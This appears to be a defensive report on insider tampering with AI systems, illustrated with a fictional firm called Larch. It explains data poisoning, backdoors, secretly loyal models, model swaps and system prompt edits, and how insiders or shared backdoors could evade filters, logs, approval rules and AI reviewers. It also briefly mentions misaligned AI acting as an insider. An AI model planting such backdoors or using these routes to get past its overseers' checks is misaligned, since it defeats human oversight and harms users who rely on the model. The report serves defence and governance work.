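# Separation of duties, independent monitoring and cryptographic commitments as controls against insider tampering with AI systems

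## What an insider can change in an AI system

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model produces useful output. People at the company that makes the model choose the data, write the training code, run the tests and operate the machines that answer users. An insider is one of these people who misuses authorised access. Insider tampering is a secret or unauthorised change that an insider makes to the system or to the records about it.

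Companies can use three kinds of control against insider tampering. Separation of duties is meant to prevent tampering by dividing a sensitive task among several people, so that no one can complete it alone. Independent monitoring is meant to detect tampering that happens anyway, by having people or systems watch the work that the person being watched cannot direct. Cryptographic commitments are published values that fix some data at a given moment. They are used to prove afterwards whether anyone changed the data.

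### Tampering and theft

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *tampering* as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. This covers an engineer who changes a system without a manager's approval, but it fits less well when the person who makes the change also grants authorisation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a wider test. It says an AI system has integrity if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a change that a chief executive approves and then hides also violates integrity.

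Stealing a model is different from tampering with it. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page, which summarises a US federal security standard, defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure and a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification or destruction. An insider who copies the weights and sells them breaches confidentiality, but the original model still works as before. Altering the weights breaches integrity and doesn't require moving any data out of the organisation, so an alarm on large outgoing transfers does little against it. NIST's definition does not mention copying, and Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, lists model theft separately from data poisoning, tampering with a model's source and tampering with its deployment.

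Theft of model weights has had more attention than tampering. The research organisation RAND has published a threat model and defences for weight theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity. They also argue that the integrity of AI is harder to protect than that of ordinary software. A reviewer can check a conventional program for tampering by reading its code, but a model learns its behaviour from data, so a poisoned dataset may leave nothing in the finished file that a person could read.

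### From data collection to serving

Larch is a fictional firm of 5,000 staff that trains and serves a single model, a general-purpose assistant. All 5,000 can send it questions. About 200 can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Forty can overwrite the files that hold the weights, and eight administrators manage the accounts, the storage and the logs. These tiers follow *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many people hold each kind of access.

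Pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, uses text gathered largely from the web, so an attacker can plant material in Larch's data without working there. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing it in public code repositories. Post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, uses example answers and human ratings that mostly come from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data. Larch's data team and the contractors who write and rate the answers can all edit it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, observe that many technology companies give such work to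 poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown.

Next, filters remove unwanted material. An insider could replace a filter with a worse one, or sabotage its development so that it never works well. Arithmetic from Banerjee and Aarne shows how much this would help an attacker. They cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Suppose that 250 would also be enough for a model of several trillion parameters, and that Larch's filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An outsider would then have to plant about 250,000 documents for 250 to survive. These would contain about 287 million tokens, or word fragments, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. An insider who can weaken the filter,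 or who can read it and write documents that evade it, needs little more than the original 250. Applying the finding to a model this large is an extrapolation, but the gap between insider and outsider does not depend on it.

During training, an insider could tamper with the code, the outside software it relies on, the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, and the weights. Research engineers have access to all of these because their jobs require it. Google warns that a backdoor written into the definition of a network's architecture can survive a complete retraining. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct edits to the weights, because zeroed weights are visible and random noise makes the model's error jump when engineers compare it with earlier saved copies, known as checkpoints. This reasoning covers only crude edits and assumes that the insider cannot also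 edit the checkpoints and error records. Banerjee and Aarne do take seriously a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the real one with it.

Evaluators then test the model for ability and safety, and Larch uses their results to decide whether to release it. Delaney and colleagues write that a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt evaluations, as well as the AI systems that companies use as automatic graders. Either could corrupt an evaluation without changing the model, by altering a score or by giving the testers a different checkpoint from the one that will be released.

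To release a model, someone picks a checkpoint and copies it to the machines that will serve the public. At Larch, a dozen release engineers can do this. Google describes tampering with this workflow as a separate risk, because a change made at this stage reaches users after testing is over.

Besides the weights, a deployed AI system relies on serving software, which loads the model and passes questions to it, and a system prompt, a page or so of standing instructions placed before each conversation. Editing the prompt requires no training run and takes effect at once. Product and operations staff can usually do this, so more people can change the prompt than the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor that someone planted months earlier. Publicly reported incidents include interference with training at ByteDance and a changed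 system prompt in Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Larch's eight administrators keep logs of every stage, which record who changed a dataset, who approved a release and what the tests found. A falsified log does not harm users by itself, but it can hide any other change, from data to serving.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by purpose into model sabotage, which makes the model worse (for instance, less intelligent or more expensive to run), and model subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, since a drop in ability shows up on ordinary benchmarks, but a subverted model may score as well as one that has not been subverted.

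An insider can subvert an AI system at three levels. The lowest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's positions. Because the slant is always there, an evaluator can expose it by asking enough political questions, although people will disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. The middle level is the basic backdoor. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for everyone except users whose files contain a certain marker, so a tester who never encounters the marker sees nothing wrong.

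The highest level is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model looks for ways to advance the attacker's interests across many situations, without waiting for a trigger. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire them soon. They add that an attacker could use the same method as for a simple backdoor, such as data poisoning. The two levels differ mainly in how capable the poisoned model is.

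Other researchers define secret loyalty differently. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same team, rates such models by how often the loyalty becomes active and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A model that waits for a password can therefore count as secretly loyal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place "narrow" secret loyalties between backdoors and the full kind, and built narrow ones in the laboratory. The top level in Banerjee and Aarne's scheme therefore remains a forecast, though a weaker version of it already exists.

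### Hashes and digital signatures

A company can use a cryptographic hash to tell whether a file has changed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital H, into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. The fingerprint is the same length even for a file of weights that fills many disks, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

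Suppose Larch's evaluators test a checkpoint on Monday and record its hash. On Friday the serving machines compute the hash of the file they have loaded. If the two hashes match, the public is getting the file that the evaluators tested, because altering even one weight would change the hash. But an insider who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash, so that the two still match.

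A digital signature protects the note. The head of evaluation uses a secret key to compute the signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one for a different hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American and allied partners, recommends hashing training datasets and having each revision signed by the person who made it.

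Neither tool checks whether the content is sound. A poisoned dataset can have a valid signature, and whoever holds the key can sign anything. The check also covers only the files that Larch puts through it. For example, rewriting the system prompt does not change the hash of the weights. Training is also hard to check this way because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change with every update, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with until the run is over.

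### Five adversaries

How well a control works depends on who is trying to bypass it. The table lists five adversaries, from least to most powerful, with their counterparts at Larch.

| Adversary | At Larch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | One of the 40 people who can overwrite the weights | Change data, code or weights in their own area of work |
| An administrator | One of the eight who run accounts, storage and logs | Also grant access, alter stored records and switch off a control |
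| A colluding pair | Two people who should check each other, at worst an engineer and an administrator | Also supply both approvals where a rule asks for two |
| An executive | The chief executive or the head of research | Also order others to act, grant exceptions and influence a review |
| The company itself | Larch's leadership and staff acting together | Change anything inside the firm, including what outsiders get to see |

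The ranking is rough, since two ordinary engineers acting together may well be weaker than one administrator who can rewrite the approval rule. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit any of these people and add skill and money to the access they already have. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, according to which the company's security standard at the time did not cover "sophisticated insiders".

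Martin and Mercer give four reasons why insiders can do more harm than outsiders: the organisation trusts them, they have legitimate access, they understand its security, and they may have authority over colleagues. The first three apply to an engineer. Banerjee and Aarne add that junior staff work directly on data and weights while attracting less notice than an executive would.

Executives differ from other insiders in their authority. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior leaders can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leadership and states as its greatest concerns for similar reasons, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* asks developers to apply strict access rules to executives too. These arguments are based on leaders' position and opportunity. Banerjee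 and Aarne's precedents (Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron) show leaders deceiving outsiders, but none involved tampering with an AI model.

AI models may also act as insiders, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues, but they are not among these five human adversaries.

The company itself is an insider only in a loose sense, because it has no employer whose trust it could betray. It belongs on the list because customers and regulators depend on what it tells them. If Larch's leadership and staff agree to serve a different model from the one they tested, every approver, monitor and log-keeper the company employs may be involved, and a bank that uses the assistant sees only its answers.

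## The theory of divided authority and independent watching

Banks and armies divided sensitive tasks between people long before they had computers, sometimes calling this "the two-man rule". In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, applied the two-man rule to software. They credited this principle to Roger Needham, who had observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

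Divided authority helps against accidents and deception as well as betrayal. If an honest engineer at Larch types her password into a fake login page, the attacker gets one key and still needs the other.

Two more of the eight principles affect how well a two-key rule works. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, including during recovery and maintenance. If Larch requires two approvals to replace the weights but lets one person restore them from a backup, a tamperer can avoid the second approval by using the backup. Least privilege means people get only the access their jobs require, which also shortens the list of suspects after an incident.

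### Certified procedures

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson built separation of duties into a model for businesses, which often care more about keeping their records correct than keeping them secret. In this model, staff can change important data only by running certified procedures. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. At Larch, one triple might let a data engineer run the duplicate-removal program on the web text. She could not edit the web text by hand or run the same program on the human ratings.

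The person who certifies a procedure is not allowed to run it. Without this ban, an engineer could certify a program that removes duplicates but also inserts poisoned documents, and run it on any dataset she chose. The ban does not stop her from certifying the program and waiting for an unsuspecting colleague to run it, so Larch would also need a rule that the author of a procedure cannot certify it.

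Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found that the model did not record who had certified what, so the security administrator had to remember the ban and enforce it by hand. Administrators also drew up the permissions by hand, and rarely redid them because the work was difficult.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, uses a purchase to explain another of Clark and Wilson's reasons for dividing tasks. Someone orders the goods, someone records the invoice, someone confirms the delivery and someone authorises the payment. A computer can check that the four records agree, but it has no sensors to check that the goods exist. If different people make the records, a false entry has to match what the others saw to pass that check. "The model passed its safety tests" is the same kind of record. Larch's software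 can confirm that an evaluator entered it, but only someone who saw the tests or reran them can confirm that it is true.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, nobody may ever hold two mutually exclusive roles. A Larch engineer who writes filters could never approve a filter change, even one written by a colleague. Simon and Zurko call this unrealistic because people often have good reasons to do both jobs. In a small team, the people who write filters may be the only ones who understand them well enough to review them.

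Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but restricts how she uses them. The simplest version stops her from using both at once. This does little against a tamperer, who can submit a change as a writer, log out, log in as a reviewer and approve it. Li and colleagues argue that such a rule serves least privilege rather than separation of duties. Object-based separation is stricter and stops anyone from acting twice on the same item, so an engineer could not correct a typing error in her own filter. Operational separation lets people combine roles as long as the combined permissions do not cover every step of a task.

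Simon and Zurko added history-based separation, which is the most flexible. A person may perform every kind of step, and may act on the same item more than once, but may not perform all the steps on the same item. An engineer could write filter 12 and approve filter 13, but not approve filter 12. The system needs a reliable record of who did what, so an administrator who can edit that record can get around the rule.

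Businesses were already using flexible forms of separation of duties that did not fit the early theory. Nash and Poland examined a commercial security product, widely used for financial transactions, whose version was sensible but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. It had two groups of authorising officers with no members in common. A manager chose officers from both groups each day, and every transaction needed approval from each group. The product kept the manager separate from the officers, but its documentation suggested that small companies could let one person both choose the officers and serve as one.

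### Approval by k of n people

Li and colleagues define separation of duties with a number, k. A task requires at least k people if no group of k−1 people holds all the permissions needed to complete it. Setting k to 2 prevents anyone from completing the task alone, and setting it to 3 also prevents any pair from completing it.

Companies usually pursue this goal by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive, but these exclusions don't always achieve it. If one role at Larch has every permission needed for a release, barring its holders from other roles doesn't help. Li and colleagues also prove that checking directly whether the goal is met is coNP-complete, which means that all known methods can become impractically slow as the problem grows. This matters little for small k. With 5,000 staff, a program needs to examine about 12.5 million pairs for k = 3, which is easy, and about 21 billion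 groups of three for k = 4, which is slower but feasible. An incomplete list of permissions is a more likely cause of failure at Larch than slow computation.

Permissions also change over time. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who orders goods, loses permission to order, gains permission to authorise payments, and then pays for his own order. He never held both permissions at once, so checking his permissions on any one day would reveal no problem. A Larch engineer could do the same by submitting a filter change on Monday, moving to the review team on Wednesday and approving her own change on Thursday. Larch could prevent this by cancelling her pending changes when she moves, or by keeping a history of each change.

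Under multi-party authorisation, a particular action runs only after k of n named people approve it. If Larch requires three of five, two corrupt approvers cannot authorise an action without a third, and work can continue when two approvers are absent. Requiring all five would give the best protection against collusion, but one person on holiday or one saboteur could then block a release.

If a program counts the approvals, anyone who can alter the program can alter the rule. Splitting a secret key avoids this. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and Larch wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. Larch picks a random number, such as 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. Each person receives the height of the line at one point, which is 12 at x = 1, 17 at x = 2 and 22 at x = 3. Any two of them can draw the line through their points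 and read the key, 7, at x = 0. One person alone can draw a line from her point to any height at x = 0, so she learns nothing about the key. To require three people, Larch would use a parabola, and to require k people, a curve of degree k−1. Real systems replace ordinary numbers with remainders after division by a large prime, because shares made with ordinary whole numbers can reveal something about the key's size.

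Any machine that splits or reassembles the key holds all of it while doing so. An insider who controls such a machine can copy the key and use it without the other holders. Threshold signature schemes reduce this risk by letting the holders sign jointly without assembling the key. But even a perfectly divided key protects only systems that require its signature, so somebody has to configure Larch's serving machines to refuse weights without a valid one.

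### Who may do what at Larch

The table divides six duties at Larch. The last column lists duties that the same person must never hold.

| Duty | Who holds it | What a dishonest holder could do | Never combined with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write data filters | The data team | Let poisoned documents through | Signing keys, logs |
| Train the model | Research engineers | Add poisoned data or swap the weights | Evaluation, release approval, signing keys, logs |
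| Evaluate the model | The evaluation team | Report a false score or test a different checkpoint | Training, signing keys, logs |
| Approve a release | Two of the twelve release engineers | Approve a model that nobody tested | Training, signing keys, logs |
| Hold part of the signing key | Four people, any three of whom can sign | Help to sign a poisoned file | All five other duties |
| Keep the logs | Staff with no other duty here | Erase the record of a change | All five other duties |

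Static separation applies to 11 of the 15 pairs. The other four are filter-writing with training, evaluation or release approval, and evaluation with release approval. Larch can use history-based separation for these, so that someone who wrote a filter for one model may approve the release of the next. Training and final evaluation need static separation because an engineer who controls both can change the model and hide the change from the tests. Signing keys and logs need it because Larch uses them to check everyone else.

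Larch does not yet comply with its own table. Any of its eight administrators could overwrite a file and then delete the log entry that records the change. Giving separate staff control of the logs would fix this, but the administrators could still grant themselves one of the other duties, which is harder to fix.

### Controls proposed for AI developers

Most of the table matches what Banerjee and Aarne recommend. They want several people to authorise each deployment, and someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The log should state who approved the deployment, what tests took place and how the model is supposed to behave.

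For training data, they propose multi-party authorisation of every change, copies in separate places and write-once storage, which lets a program add a record but not alter or delete it. Such storage protects a dataset only after it is written, so if the documents were already poisoned, Larch will preserve them in that state.

One proposal for filters is to give each stage to a separate team, so that one might handle spam and another hidden messages. An insider on one team would not know how to write a document that passes the whole pipeline. Another proposal is to run canary tests, in which the company plants documents that a working filter should catch. If the documents get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. Different people should write the canaries and the filters, since an insider who recognises the canaries can make sure the filter catches them. Even secret canaries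 may fail to expose a filter that works normally except for one pattern chosen by the attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that the friction keeps companies from adopting them. Dividing the filter teams may produce worse filters, because people who cannot see the whole pipeline have trouble improving it. The division also concentrates power in the few who can see the whole pipeline, which makes them the insiders most worth recruiting.

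Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping a full record of training by saving the weights, data and other settings at every step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving it 100,000 times would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes, before counting anything else. Larch could store occasional checkpoints, but this would leave gaps in the record. Banerjee and Aarne say that a scalable solution needs more research.

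### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each of two approvers has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the probability that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Approvers at the same company are rarely independent. They may share a manager, a grievance or a recruiter from the same intelligence service. If each is corrupt with probability p, and the correlation between them is ρ, the probability that both are corrupt is

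p² + ρp(1−p).

The first term is the probability of a double failure if the two events are independent, and the second is their covariance. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 0.11%. This fairly weak correlation makes a double failure about 11 times as likely as it would be under independence. Once Larch learns that one approver is corrupt, the chance that the other is too is about 11% rather than 1%.

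These inputs are assumptions that nobody has measured for AI companies, but the formula can still help Larch choose approvers. If drawing them from different departments halved the correlation, the risk would fall to about 0.06%. Adding approvers helps less when they all answer to one executive. If there is a 0.1% chance that the executive will successfully order all of them to approve a bad change, the risk can't fall below 0.1%, however many approvers Larch adds.

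The calculation also assumes that an honest approver will stop a bad change, but one who signs without reading adds little protection. Experiments on reviewers give a better idea of how often they notice tampering.

### False alarms

Independent monitoring is meant to catch what the approvers miss. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a system that reliably records break-ins to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get into the cabinet, but the owner will see the damage. They warned that such recording works less well in computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage along with any records stored inside the system. A monitor therefore has to keep its records where the people it watches cannot change them.

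A different problem is that when tampering is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose Larch monitors all 5,000 staff, one of whom is a tamperer, and the monitor always flags the tamperer but also flags 1% of honest people. It will produce about 50 false alarms and one true one, so only about 2% of the people it flags have done anything wrong. If Larch repeats this every month, its investigators will face about 600 false alarms a year. They may start to dismiss alarms quickly, including the true one.

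Separation of duties makes monitoring easier by reducing the number of people to watch. If the monitor watches only the 40 people who can overwrite the weights, and one of them is the tamperer, it will flag 0.4 honest people on average, so investigators can look into every alarm properly. Watching the smaller group helps only if the access list is accurate, since a tamperer who has quietly obtained the same access will not be on it.

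A second test can also cut false alarms. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's mistakes, only about one honest person in 10,000 will fail both. Two tests that both flag late-night work would do much worse, since an engineer rushing to finish a release would fail both.

### Penalties, bribes and outside auditors

Monitoring can also discourage people from tampering in the first place. In the simplest model, a rational insider holds back if

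chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

If someone offers a Larch engineer $2 million to plant a backdoor, and she regards dismissal and prosecution as equivalent to losing $5 million, Larch needs at least a 40% chance of catching her to deter her. Suppose the monitor flags her and 50 other people, but the investigators only have time to check ten of them, chosen at random. Her chance of being caught is about 20%, which makes the expected penalty about $1 million. That is less than the bribe, so she gains by accepting.

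The size of the penalty is uncertain too. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where foreign governments are involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether it covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access. An insider who plans to leave the country may expect no penalty.

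Deterrence is weakest when an insider stands to gain the most. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could give executives an unprecedented temptation to subvert their own models. Even certain detection may not deter an executive who expects to gain lasting political power, particularly if detection comes only after he has gained it. Larch therefore has to prevent tampering by this kind of insider.

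The insider can also share the gain with whoever is supposed to catch him. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, which he can hide but not fabricate, and the worker can pay him to hide it. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to report as the worker would pay for silence, or by reducing what the worker stands to lose from a report.

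Larch could outbid an engineer who offers a reviewer a few thousand dollars, but it could not easily outbid a foreign government. Large rewards also tempt supervisors to invent evidence, which Tirole's model assumes they cannot do. At Larch, a log-keeper might be able to forge an entry and then claim the reward, so the people who earn rewards for reports should not keep the logs.

A company can make bribery harder by choosing reviewers at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested. Suppose that two of Larch's twelve release engineers have agreed to collude. If one submits a change and Larch draws a reviewer from the other eleven, it picks the partner about 9% of the time. Any of the other ten might expose the plan. The first draw must be binding, because otherwise the engineer could withdraw the change and resubmit it until Larch picks her partner.

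Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée (1993) added an external auditor to this kind of model. The internal auditor costs little but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive and does not collude. In their model it can be best to use the external auditor at random, so that the internal auditor and the manager never know whether anyone will check their account. For Larch this would mean paying outsiders to repeat a few evaluations each year, without telling staff which ones.

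The conclusion depends on the external auditor's honesty. If Larch's chief executive selects the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor has a reason to please him. An auditor appointed by the board or a regulator would come closer to meeting the model's assumptions. The auditor also needs to choose which checkpoint to test, since otherwise Larch can hand over one that hasn't been tampered with.

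### Who can change the rule

Each of these controls has an administrator who can change it. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this problem in 1975. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file, one should check whether he has access, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

They describe two arrangements for the power to change permissions. Under hierarchical control, authorisations form a tree in which one governs changes to another. At Larch, the person at the top of the tree could cancel the two-approver rule in a minute. Under self control, each authorisation specifies who may change it. Larch could use this to require two approvers for any change to the number of approvers. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) note that some access-control models already allow for an administrator who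 may not be fully trusted.

Requiring a second person's approval stops an administrator who uses the normal controls, but not one who can replace the software that enforces them, or an executive who tells two subordinates to approve the change. Companies also have legitimate reasons to allow an override. For example, they may not want to wait for a second approver if a faulty filter is deleting good data overnight. The usual remedies for insider bypass put some safeguard beyond the administrator's or executive's reach.

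One option is to give outside organisations some parts of the signing key. Larch's key has four parts, and signing takes three. If two Larch employees hold one part each and outside organisations hold the other two, neither side can sign alone, even if the chief executive orders both employees to cooperate. But he can still order the operations team to turn off the signature check on the serving machines, which makes the key unnecessary. The outsiders might also sign a file without knowing what is in it. They would therefore need their own evidence from the evaluation and a way to confirm that the machines still check signatures.

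Larch could also have the head of security and the log-keepers report to a committee of the board, and let only that committee dismiss them. An executive who wanted to suppress an alarm would then have to persuade people whose careers he does not control. This helps less if he controls the board, for example through a majority of the voting shares. The committee depends on the people below it for information, so it should be able to hire its own experts.

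If an outside organisation receives a copy of each log entry as it is made, an administrator at Larch cannot erase the entry later. He can cut the connection, but the outsider will notice that entries have stopped arriving. The arrangement doesn't prevent false entries or unlogged changes, and it relies on the outsider to keep the copy intact. Cryptographic logs are meant to reduce that reliance.

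All three options leave the power to override in place but make it harder to use secretly, since an executive would have to involve more people or leave a visible gap. Larch could also allow emergency overrides that take effect at once, alert the board and the outside log-holder automatically, and expire after a day unless a second person confirms them. The objection still fully applies to the company as a whole, because if all of Larch cooperates, it can run a second set of serving machines that have no signature check and send no logs.

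### AI systems as second reviewers

An engineer may ask an AI model to write a change and another copy of the model to review it. Whether the review counts as a second approval depends on why a second party is required. Simon and Zurko insist that companies separate duties between users, and one user may have several accounts. Two copies of a model under the same engineer's control resemble two accounts that belong to her, especially if she writes the reviewer's instructions or can repeat the review until the change passes.

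The correlation formula gives a second reason to doubt that one copy of a model can check another. If the model has a backdoor, both copies have it, so the correlation is close to 1 and the probability that both are compromised is p. With p = 1%, the risk stays at 1%, while two independent reviewers would reduce it to 0.01%. A second copy may still catch ordinary mistakes that the first one missed, since it starts from different instructions. But it may miss a planted flaw, because the attacker can train the model both to write the flaw and to ignore it.

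Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. Larch could do the same by using another company's model as the reviewer. An insider at Larch would then have to compromise both models, or write a change that fools the outside one. The models would not be fully independent if both developers trained on the same public web pages, because one poisoned page could affect both.

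Even an independent model cannot be deterred by the threat of losing a job or going to prison, as a human approver can. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, the entity that receives permissions, as the unit of accountability in a computer system. On that definition, Larch can treat an AI review as monitoring and let it block a change, but it should still require a second person to approve the change and answer for it.

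## What developers, auditors and laws say is done

US federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and many private companies use it too. AI companies have published policies on insiders, lawmakers have begun to require reports, and researchers have proposed audits. Most of these documents describe what an organisation intends or recommends, and outsiders have checked very little of it.

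### The NIST controls

Control AC-5 in the catalogue, on separation of duties, requires an organisation that adopts it to decide which duties to separate, write them down and set people's access to match. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the controls, lists AC-5 for moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation can leave it out for a system whose failure would do little damage.

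NIST mostly lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's advice that the people who administer access should not also administer audit functions. Larch's eight administrators do both. NIST says AC-5 is meant to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so following it gives Larch no assurance against two people who cooperate.

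Another control, AU-9, protects logs. In an older version that STIG Viewer reproduces, NIST explains that people with privileged access can block the logging of their own actions or change the records afterwards.

NIST offers several ways to strengthen AU-9. Open Security Architecture, another site that reproduces the controls, lists one for moderate-impact systems, which is to let only a chosen group of privileged users manage the logs. High-impact systems also need cryptographic protection and a copy of the logs on a physically separate machine. The site gives no impact level for write-once storage or for requiring two people to approve before records are deleted or moved. Larch could therefore meet the standard for a high-impact system even if one log manager could delete both copies.

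NIST advises organisations that require two approvers to rotate the job among different people to make collusion harder. It makes an exception for emergencies in which a delay could endanger the public or the environment.

Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which users may manage the logs, so an auditor who confirms that Larch complies confirms only that Larch follows its own choices.

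Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some leading AI developers hire accounting firms to examine their conventional security controls and produce SOC 2 reports. The researchers consider this kind of auditing mature, but find that outside assessment of AI-specific problems, such as protecting model weights, is far less developed. A company could have a good SOC 2 report even if no outsider had checked who can edit its training data.

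### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 RAND published five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, each corresponding to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay from the team behind Delaney and colleagues' report, defines a system at security level 3 (SL3) as one that can probably stop criminal gangs or insiders. A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities, such as national intelligence agencies. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

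These short definitions treat insiders as one group. SL3 may be enough against a Larch engineer with a grievance, but if a foreign intelligence service recruits her, Larch faces the kind of attacker that SL4 and SL5 describe. The definitions also don't distinguish the engineer from an administrator who can switch off the controls.

The essay rates the security of frontier AI companies, those with the most capable models, at roughly SL3, which is one outsider's judgement from public information. That rating looks generous for Anthropic, which had already said that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.

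According to the essay, Anthropic also has some measures that are closer to SL4. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. This could stop an engineer from running her own tampering tool, though she could still misuse an approved one. Another is a limit on how fast data can leave the network. SL4 requires hardware to enforce this limit, but Anthropic enforces it in the network. Either version would slow the theft of weights but not tampering with them.

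### Anthropic's promises about insiders

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Readers can use the log to trace how the company's promises about insiders have changed.

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described the security measures it was planning for ASL-3, a set of protections for models above certain levels of capability. It called the descriptions non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place, without specifying which. Staff would no longer have permanent, high-privilege access to model weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Production code would need review, and the security team would review changes to infrastructure.

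Anthropic also planned to collect its main security logs in one place, set up automatic alerts for access to important assets and plant fake model weights as bait. An insider threat programme would encourage staff to report risks, and outside specialists would simulate attacks by insiders.

Anthropic said it restricted access to the weights to prevent theft. Some of the measures would also help against tampering, since a reviewer might notice a malicious change to production code and a person without access cannot overwrite the weights. But the list has no equivalent rule requiring a second person to approve changes to training data.

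In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders ASL-3 was supposed to cover. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic made the change in a footnote and described it as a minor revision. At Larch, the old wording would exclude an expert administrator working for a foreign government. The new wording would also exclude an equally expert administrator acting alone, and a junior engineer whom a foreign government had blackmailed into making a simple change.

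Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more investment in security than it had made so far. This is more informative than a general promise to manage insider risk, because customers can learn from it which attackers the standard was not built to stop.

Anthropic introduced such reports in version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company had committed in the original version to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

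Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, reserves its strictest provisions on insiders for models that cross its threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer then be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument should take account of unauthorised changes to models, and would probably require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone up to the chief executive.

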